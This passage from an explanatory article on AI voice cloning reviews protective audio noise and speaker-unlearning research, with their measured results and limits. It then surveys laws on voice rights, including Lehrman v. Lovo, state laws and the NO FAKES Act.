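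SafeSpeech also worked against five zero-shot models. F5-TTS's similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094, and FishSpeech scored highest on protected clips, at 0.301. Zhang and colleagues count a voice as cloned if its similarity exceeds 0.25, so FishSpeech still succeeded by that standard.

### E2E-VGuard

A person who collects recordings from the internet rarely has transcripts, so cloning services and fine-tuning tools often produce them with a speech recogniser. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, presented in November 2025) describes noise that disturbs several speaker encoders at once and also makes the recogniser transcribe the wrong words. A model trained on the recordings and these transcripts links text to the wrong sounds.

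The team, which shares members with SafeSpeech's, tested 16 open models, six with fine-tuning and ten with zero-shot cloning. The table shows results for five of the models. Word error rates can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors.

| Model | Similarity, unprotected | Similarity, SafeSpeech | Similarity, E2E-VGuard | Words wrong, unprotected (%) | Words wrong, SafeSpeech (%) | Words wrong, E2E-VGuard (%) |
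|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS, fine-tuned | 0.710 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 7.8 | 105.5 | 95.7 |
| CosyVoice, fine-tuned | 0.700 | 0.459 | 0.091 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 21.6 |
| Index-TTS, zero-shot | 0.674 | 0.244 | 0.196 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Spark-TTS, zero-shot | 0.666 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 1.3 | 23.9 | 33.4 |
| FireRedTTS-1S, zero-shot | 0.655 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

E2E-VGuard did well against CosyVoice partly because the team used CosyVoice's own speaker encoder to compute the noise. The zero-shot results are a fairer test, and in those the noise hid the voice but mostly left the words clear.

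The best evidence that the noise works on unfamiliar systems comes from tests on the commercial cloning services of ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, where the noise reduced average similarity across the three from 0.689 to 0.203.

An independent test gives some support to the general approach. In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues also applied four kinds of protective noise to the reference recordings. SafeSpeech and a variant of it disrupted most of the models, though by widely varying amounts. The test did not include E2E-VGuard.

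### Compression and audibility

Both methods still worked fairly well after MP3 compression. After compression, BERT-VITS2 trained on SafeSpeech recordings scored 0.261 for similarity, just over the team's threshold, but 94 percent of the words were still wrong. With E2E-VGuard, compression raised the similarity of GPT-SoVITS, another fine-tuned model, from 0.074 to 0.154 and cut its word errors from 69 to 42 percent. Processing can weaken protective noise, so these figures don't guarantee protection.

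Listeners can hear the noise. In SafeSpeech's listening test, 98 percent of answers identified the protected and original recordings as the same speaker, but the 80 participants rated the protected ones 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness. E2E-VGuard's 36 listeners rated protected clips 3.52 and the originals 4.79. E2E-VGuard describes its goal as recordings that people can still use normally, which is a lower standard than recordings that sound unchanged. The method also takes about 98 seconds per recording on a high-end graphics card, so a phone app would probably have to send the audio to a server.

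### Removing a speaker from a model

A person can't add noise to every recording of their voice, so researchers have also tried to make models unable to copy specific voices. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data does not prevent copying, because a zero-shot model can copy voices that were not in that data.

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) trained F5-TTS further on data that excluded ten of the people in its original training set. The model's similarity score for those ten people barely changed, going from 0.657 to 0.656.

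The model therefore has to learn to respond differently to certain voices. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that trains a model to use a random voice when given a clip of a speaker it is meant to forget. They argue that always using the same altered voice would be risky, since someone could work out the alteration and reverse it.

In March 2026, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues adapted this idea to StyleTTS2 in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*. They divided the speakers into a forget set, whose voices the model should no longer copy, and a retain set, whose voices it should copy as before. In training, the model normally receives a clip from a retained speaker and learns to produce a numerical description of that speaker's voice. Half the time, the team swapped in a clip from a forgotten speaker but kept the retained speaker's description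 as the target. The model thus learned to produce a retained speaker's voice when given a clip of a forgotten speaker.

Their strongest version also penalises any remaining likeness to the forget set:

L = ‖z − z_r‖² + max( 0, ‖z − z_r‖² − ‖z − z_f‖² + 0.3 )

Here z is the model's description of the voice, z_r is the retained speaker's and z_f is a forgotten speaker's. The second term applies only when the clip comes from the forget set. If the squared distance is 0.2 to the retained voice and 0.4 to the forgotten one, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1. The penalty falls to zero if the squared distance to the forgotten voice is at least 0.5 and the other distance stays at 0.2.

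To measure suppression, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared each clone with its reference clip. They also calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen clone of a retained speaker scores higher for similarity than a randomly chosen clone of a forgotten one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two groups, and 1 means that they separate them completely. The table shows the strongest version's results for speakers from the model's training data.

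| Speakers to forget | Similarity, retained | Similarity, forgotten | AUC | Words wrong, forgotten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the change | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 7.86 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 5.25 |

The method worked well when the model had to forget one speaker, and it didn't affect how well the model copied other voices, but with 100 speakers to forget, the model became worse at copying everyone. The team attributes this to crowding, because moving away from one forgotten voice can bring the output closer to another.

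The team also compared each clone with the other people in the forget set. With 15 or 100 speakers to forget, the closest match still scored at least 0.91 on average, which the team calls an unsolved leak of identity. That may be too pessimistic, because somebody in a large enough group will resemble almost any voice. An ideal filter, which replaced every forgotten speaker's clip with a retained speaker's, also scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the same measure.

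The voices of people outside the training data were easier to suppress, with an AUC of 0.99 for one speaker and 0.81 for fifteen. This is encouraging because most people who ask for protection will probably be in this group. But the experiments covered only one model and one speaker encoder, used no human listeners, and did not test whether an attacker could restore the forgotten voices.

### Changing the output instead of the weights

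Lee and colleagues suppress a voice while the model is generating speech. They average the model's internal numbers over 30 other speakers, find the direction in which the protected person differs from this average, and remove the part of the numbers that lies in that direction. Protecting another person requires one recording of them and no training. Their version of the 2025 method took 430 hours of training on two graphics processors to suppress ten speakers.

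For people whose voices were not in F5-TTS's training data, speaker similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. Lee and colleagues report no loss for other speakers, because they leave the model unchanged for them. This assumes the provider always recognises who is speaking in a clip.

A filter that protects a person's voice has to recognize it first, and this is a serious obstacle. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that replaced any reference clip that software matched to a speaker the model was supposed to forget. Even with only one such speaker, similarity for the retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as when the filter deliberately swapped in someone else's voice. The filter had apparently mistaken nearly everyone for the protected person. A stricter threshold would help, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can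 remove an external filter, which is the main argument for changing the model's weights instead.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Few adults meet SafeSpeech's condition that an attacker has no unprotected recordings of them. Nobody can add noise to interviews and videos that strangers have already downloaded, and a fraudster can still record a phone call.

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect live speech by playing noise through a loudspeaker while a volunteer read aloud. At 50 decibels, roughly the background level of a quiet office, three cloning models failed to copy the voice from a phone recording made half a metre away. At 40 decibels, only two failed. The method could work at a public talk, but few people would want the noise playing during every phone call.

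Protective noise makes most sense for new recordings that a company might collect in bulk to train a model, because a company gathering thousands of voices is unlikely to look for a copy of each without the noise. Audiobook narrators are an obvious group to protect, but sound quality is part of what they sell, so they may not accept audible noise.

Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because a protected recording stays the same once it is online while new cloning models keep appearing. SafeSpeech's weak result on CosyVoice shows how much protection can vary even between existing models. Removing a speaker from a model has a similar limit because it changes only that model. Copies downloaded earlier can still clone the voice, and the next developer has to repeat the removal.

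Both defences can also harm the people they are meant to protect. If the only surviving recordings of someone who has lost their speech contain protective noise, a speaking aid may copy the wrong voice. Keeping the clean originals somewhere private avoids this problem. A model trained to unlearn a person's voice won't copy it for that person either, unless the provider keeps an unmodified version for customers who pass a consent check.

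Removing many people's voices would require a register of protected voices, much larger than providers' existing lists of blocked voices. Someone would have to store a sample or an embedding for each person, and a leak of the samples would give fraudsters a collection of voices to clone. People might trust a public body more than a cloning company to hold this data, but every developer would still have to use the register. The method that changes a model's weights already works poorly with 100 voices. Whoever ran the register would also have to check that each voice belonged to the person submitting it. Otherwise a rival could register an actor's voice and stop the actor from licensing it.

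## What rights does the law give people over their voices?

According to their lawsuit, the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage each recorded scripts for strangers who had contacted them on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. The strangers, who worked for the voice company Lovo, used false names and promised that the recordings were for internal or academic purposes only. The actors later came across their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. Lovo was selling clones of the voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

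Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo in federal court, and on 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which of their 16 claims could go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish what Lovo did. The table summarises the main results as Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami describe them in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*.

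| Claim | Result | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | Fiverr messages can form a written contract, even under false names |
| Copyright: Lovo used Sage's actual recording in its marketing | Goes ahead | The licence didn't allow this use |
| Copyright: Lovo trained its model on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint didn't explain how the training worked |
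| Copyright: the clones copy the actors' voices | Dismissed | Copyright protects recordings, not voices |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a brand |
| New York civil rights law | Goes ahead | Lovo used the voices commercially without consent |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo overstated its rights to the voices |

### Why copyright didn't help

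US copyright law protects the particular sounds fixed in a recording. It allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates them, however closely, so a tribute band doesn't infringe the copyright in the original singer's recordings. Lehrman and Sage argued that Lovo's model reproduced their pitch, timbre, breathiness and many other qualities. Oetken answered that copyright doesn't cover "this kind of imperfect mimicry", according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), and that the actors were really asking for copyright in their voices themselves.

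Under this reasoning, the legal result depends on how the software works. VoCo, the 2016 prototype, built new words out of snippets of the speaker's own recordings, so the owner of those recordings might have had a copyright claim. A modern model generates every sound from scratch and may produce a closer copy, but the owner has no such claim over the output. The training claim is different because a developer normally has to copy the recordings to train on them. Lovo asserted in a single sentence that its training was fair use, an exception to copyright, and Oetken wanted a fuller argument before ruling on the question.

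Trademark law protects signs that show who makes or endorses a product. A celebrity's voice in an advert can be such a sign, but Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that Lovo's customers were buying the voices themselves. The customers knew the voices were AI clones and had never heard of Lehrman or Sage, so they couldn't have thought either actor was endorsing anything.

The claim under New York's Civil Rights Law fitted the facts much better. Sections 50 and 51 forbid using a living person's name, image or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital copies of living people and that the actors had missed its one-year deadline. Oetken rejected both arguments. On the deadline, he reasoned that the model arguably copies the voices again every time it generates a clip. If other courts agree, a company can't escape such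 a claim just because it made the clone years ago.

In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, the law professor Tushnet (2025) calls the opinion a useful map of the issues. But the actors may never get a final judgment, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells what it owns. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had sued on behalf of other people as well as themselves, and if a thousand people shared all of Lovo's assets, each would get about $245.

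### State laws

Like New York, Tennessee protects voices by law. Its ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, gives everyone, famous or not, a right in their voice, and covers simulations as well as real recordings. It also applies to people who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to copy voices or likenesses without permission. Record companies can enforce the right for artists they have under exclusive contract.

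In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford under California law over an advert that used a soundalike, but its reasoning covered only distinctive and widely known voices. A California law in force since January 2025 is more useful to a working actor. It voids a contract term that lets a company use a digital copy of someone's voice for work they would otherwise have done in person, if the term doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for them. Another California law protects dead performers' voices and likenesses against unauthorised digital replicas.

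Illinois regulates an earlier step, the collection of voice data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a "voiceprint", and people can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A speaker embedding closely resembles a voiceprint, since developers train encoders to tell people apart. A plain recording probably isn't a voiceprint, so a model that continues a reference recording without computing an embedding might fall outside the law even if its clone is just as good. Google's decision to block voice replication through AI Studio in Illinois suggests that companies take the legal risk seriously.

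### What federal agencies can do

In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using a cloned voice in an automated call. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million under a separate law against falsified caller ID. It is less clear whether the 1991 law covers a fraudster who speaks live and only converts the sound of his voice, because a person still chooses every word.

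The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about safety. In its complaint about Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America asks the FTC to use this power. Since April 2024, an FTC rule has also specifically forbidden impersonating companies and government agencies, which lets the FTC go to court for refunds and penalties. The rule covers a caller who pretends to be from a bank or a sheriff's office, but not one who pretends to be someone's daughter. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover the impersonation of private individuals.

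### The NO FAKES Act

Supporters of a federal law want everyone to have the kind of protection that currently depends on the state. One such bill, the NO FAKES Act, has gone through four versions in about three years, starting with a 2023 draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senators introduced the latest version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

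The committee's text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a property right over digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as that person. People could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime. A licence would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and last no more than ten years, unless a union agreement covers digital replicas. After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time while the voice remained in public use, up to 70 years after the death.

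Under the committee's text, the bill would make people liable for knowingly publishing an unauthorised replica, but not for making one and keeping it private. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, therefore overstates the bill's reach when it writes in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that anyone who creates a replica could be sued.

The bill also wouldn't cover most cloning tools. It covers a tool only if its maker designed it primarily to copy specifically identified people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if somebody markets it for that purpose. A website advertising an unauthorised generator of one singer's voice would be covered. ElevenLabs and ZONOS3-Mini almost certainly would not, because they can copy almost anybody and have many legitimate uses. The bill therefore wouldn't require providers to run the consent checks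 that some now use.

"Readily identifiable" may be hard to apply to people who aren't famous, because the bill doesn't specify whose recognition counts. A voice actor's colleagues might recognise her clone, while a stranger couldn't identify even a real recording of her. The bill protects the publisher of a replica that resembles someone purely by coincidence, as long as the person isn't publicly known or the voice has no commercial value. This protection would matter for voices that a model invents from a written description.

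### What platforms would have to do

A US law known as Section 230 normally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The bill would count as an intellectual property law, so victims could sue platforms. A platform could avoid liability by removing a replica as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific file or piece of material. If the fingerprint is a simple hash, saving the clip in a different format would get past it.

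A victim could claim actual losses plus the violator's profits, or these fixed amounts if they are higher:

| Who published the replica or left it online | Damages for each work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 |

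A platform that ignored the rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays or copies of one clip. Labelling a clip as AI-generated would not be a defence.

The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody under certain conditions. It also exempts fleeting uses. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Libraries and non-profit schools have their own exemptions.

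### The argument about free speech

MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) reports supporters' arguments that the right belongs to everyone and not just celebrities, that parody and news stay protected, and that one national rule would reduce litigation. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). YouTube and TikTok, which would have to carry out the removals, also support it.

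The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. It argues in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that the bill would add to internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content.

The bill's own numbers support NetChoice's point. Suppose a politician complains about a satirical clip, and the platform thinks a court would side with the satirist nine times out of ten. If it leaves the clip online, its expected bill for damages is:

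0.1 × $25,000 = $2,500

Legal fees would come on top of that. Removing the clip costs almost nothing, so a cautious platform would remove it even if it believed the clip was lawful. The bill softens the penalty for platforms that have a registered contact for complaints and reasonably believed that a clip wasn't a digital replica. But an obvious clone of a politician in a sketch is a digital replica, and the bill doesn't give the same protection to a platform that reasonably believed the sketch was satire.

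A satirist could object, but this would be harder than complaining. The satirist would have to sign on paper in front of a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically. The satirist would also have to give an address, which the platform passes on to the complainant, and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. Even then, the platform could decide not to restore the clip. If it did restore the clip, it would have to wait at least 14 days, so a joke posted a week before an election would come back after the vote.

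Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip in a notice, or doesn't consider in good faith whether an exemption applies, would owe at least $25,000. That should discourage companies from sending notices in bulk without checking them, but the satirist would have to go to court to enforce it. It would be simpler to extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to satire and the other exemptions, and to let people object with an electronic signature.

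The bill would also only partly replace state laws with a single national rule. It would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's and New York's, and newer state laws on election fakes and sexual content. Actors would benefit from keeping their claims under these laws, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

### Where the bill stands

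On 30 September 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico, Ted Cruz objected, though he had supported the bill in committee. He asked whether it could cover AI videos like those Donald Trump shares, or satire like The Onion's. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, said it was more ready than any other AI-related bill.

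Senate leaders can still schedule an ordinary vote on the bill despite Cruz's objection, but it expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If both chambers haven't passed it by then, its sponsors will have to start again. Cruz pointed out that his own law against publishing sexually explicit images without consent, real or AI-generated, had passed, but that law does little about cloned voices.

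### Approaches outside the United States

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio so that software can recognise it, and requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a discreet disclosure. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so the deadline for those systems depends on the final amendments. A company that sells an actor's cloned voice without permission could satisfy Article 50 by labelling it, but the label would not protect the company under the NO FAKES Act.

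In 2025 the Danish government proposed a right against realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The right would allow satire and last for 50 years after death, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. In July 2026, the law firm CMS relayed a news report that Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands already had "effective laws" protecting personality (*When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent*, 2026). That could refer to older Danish rules, so it doesn't confirm that the new right is in force.

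British law gives people no general right to their own voices. CMS describes a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trademarks and passing off, which is a claim against people who trade on somebody else's reputation. A passing-off claim is expensive and probably works only for the very famous. Taylor Swift has applied for trademarks on phrases such as "Hey, it's Taylor", but a trademark on a phrase doesn't protect the sound of a voice saying something else. As of July 2026, the UK government had announced a consultation on digital replicas for that summer but no legislation. Gayanne Potter, the Scottish actor whose voice ScotRail used, would therefore have to rely mainly on her contract and on data protection law.

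A Chinese court has already decided a case similar to Lehrman and Sage's. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice much as it protects their image. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor after a media company passed her audiobook recordings to a software company, which used them to make a TTS voice. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this didn't entitle it to let others clone her voice. It ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The court also ruled on when a clone is identifiable, which the NO FAKES Act leaves open. It held that a clone is identifiable if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can link its timbre, intonation and pronunciation to the speaker.

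### Scam victims and voice actors

The table groups these laws by what they mainly cover. "Publisher" means the person or company that offers a clone for sale or makes it public.

| Law | Mainly reaches | Use to a scam victim | Use to a voice actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York civil rights law | Publisher | None | High |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Publisher, some tools | None | High |
| Illinois biometric law | Companies that collect voiceprints | None | Some |
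| FCC ruling | Deceptive or unwanted calls | Small sums, if the caller can pay | None |
| FTC impersonation rule | Deceptive use | Possible refund, but not for fake relatives | None |
| NO FAKES Act (not yet law) | Publisher, platform, a few tools | Little | High |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tool, professional user | Little | Little |
| China's Civil Code | Publisher and its suppliers | None | High |

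Voice actors do best under laws that let them sue whoever sells the clone. They can identify the seller, which usually has some money, and can prove whose voice it is. Rules on contracts may help even more, because many disputes begin with a recording that the actor made willingly. If a licence has to describe how the recording will be used, an actor can see before signing that a company wants to clone her voice. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped Lovo's staff from lying to Lehrman and Sage, but it would have left Lovo without a valid licence.

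The NO FAKES Act would also help people like Eric Eiswert, the school principal in the fake racist recording. If it had been law, he could have sent platforms a notice and asked a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader.

The NO FAKES Act would do much less about fraud, although its sponsors often mention it, because the bill covers only replicas made available to the public. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill as a defence against "scammers and online predators". That is fair for fake celebrity endorsements, which need a public audience, but the man who called Deborah Del Mastro played a voice to one person. Even if the bill covered that call, the right would belong to her daughter, whose voice he apparently copied, and not to Del Mastro, who lost the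 money.

Fraud is already a crime, whatever voice the caller uses. A new right over voices wouldn't help Del Mastro find the caller or get $5,400 back from Mexico. Rules for banks can help victims more. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most individuals who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim doesn't have to find the fraudster or prove that the voice was a clone. But the rule covers only payments within the UK, so it wouldn't have covered a transfer like Del Mastro's.
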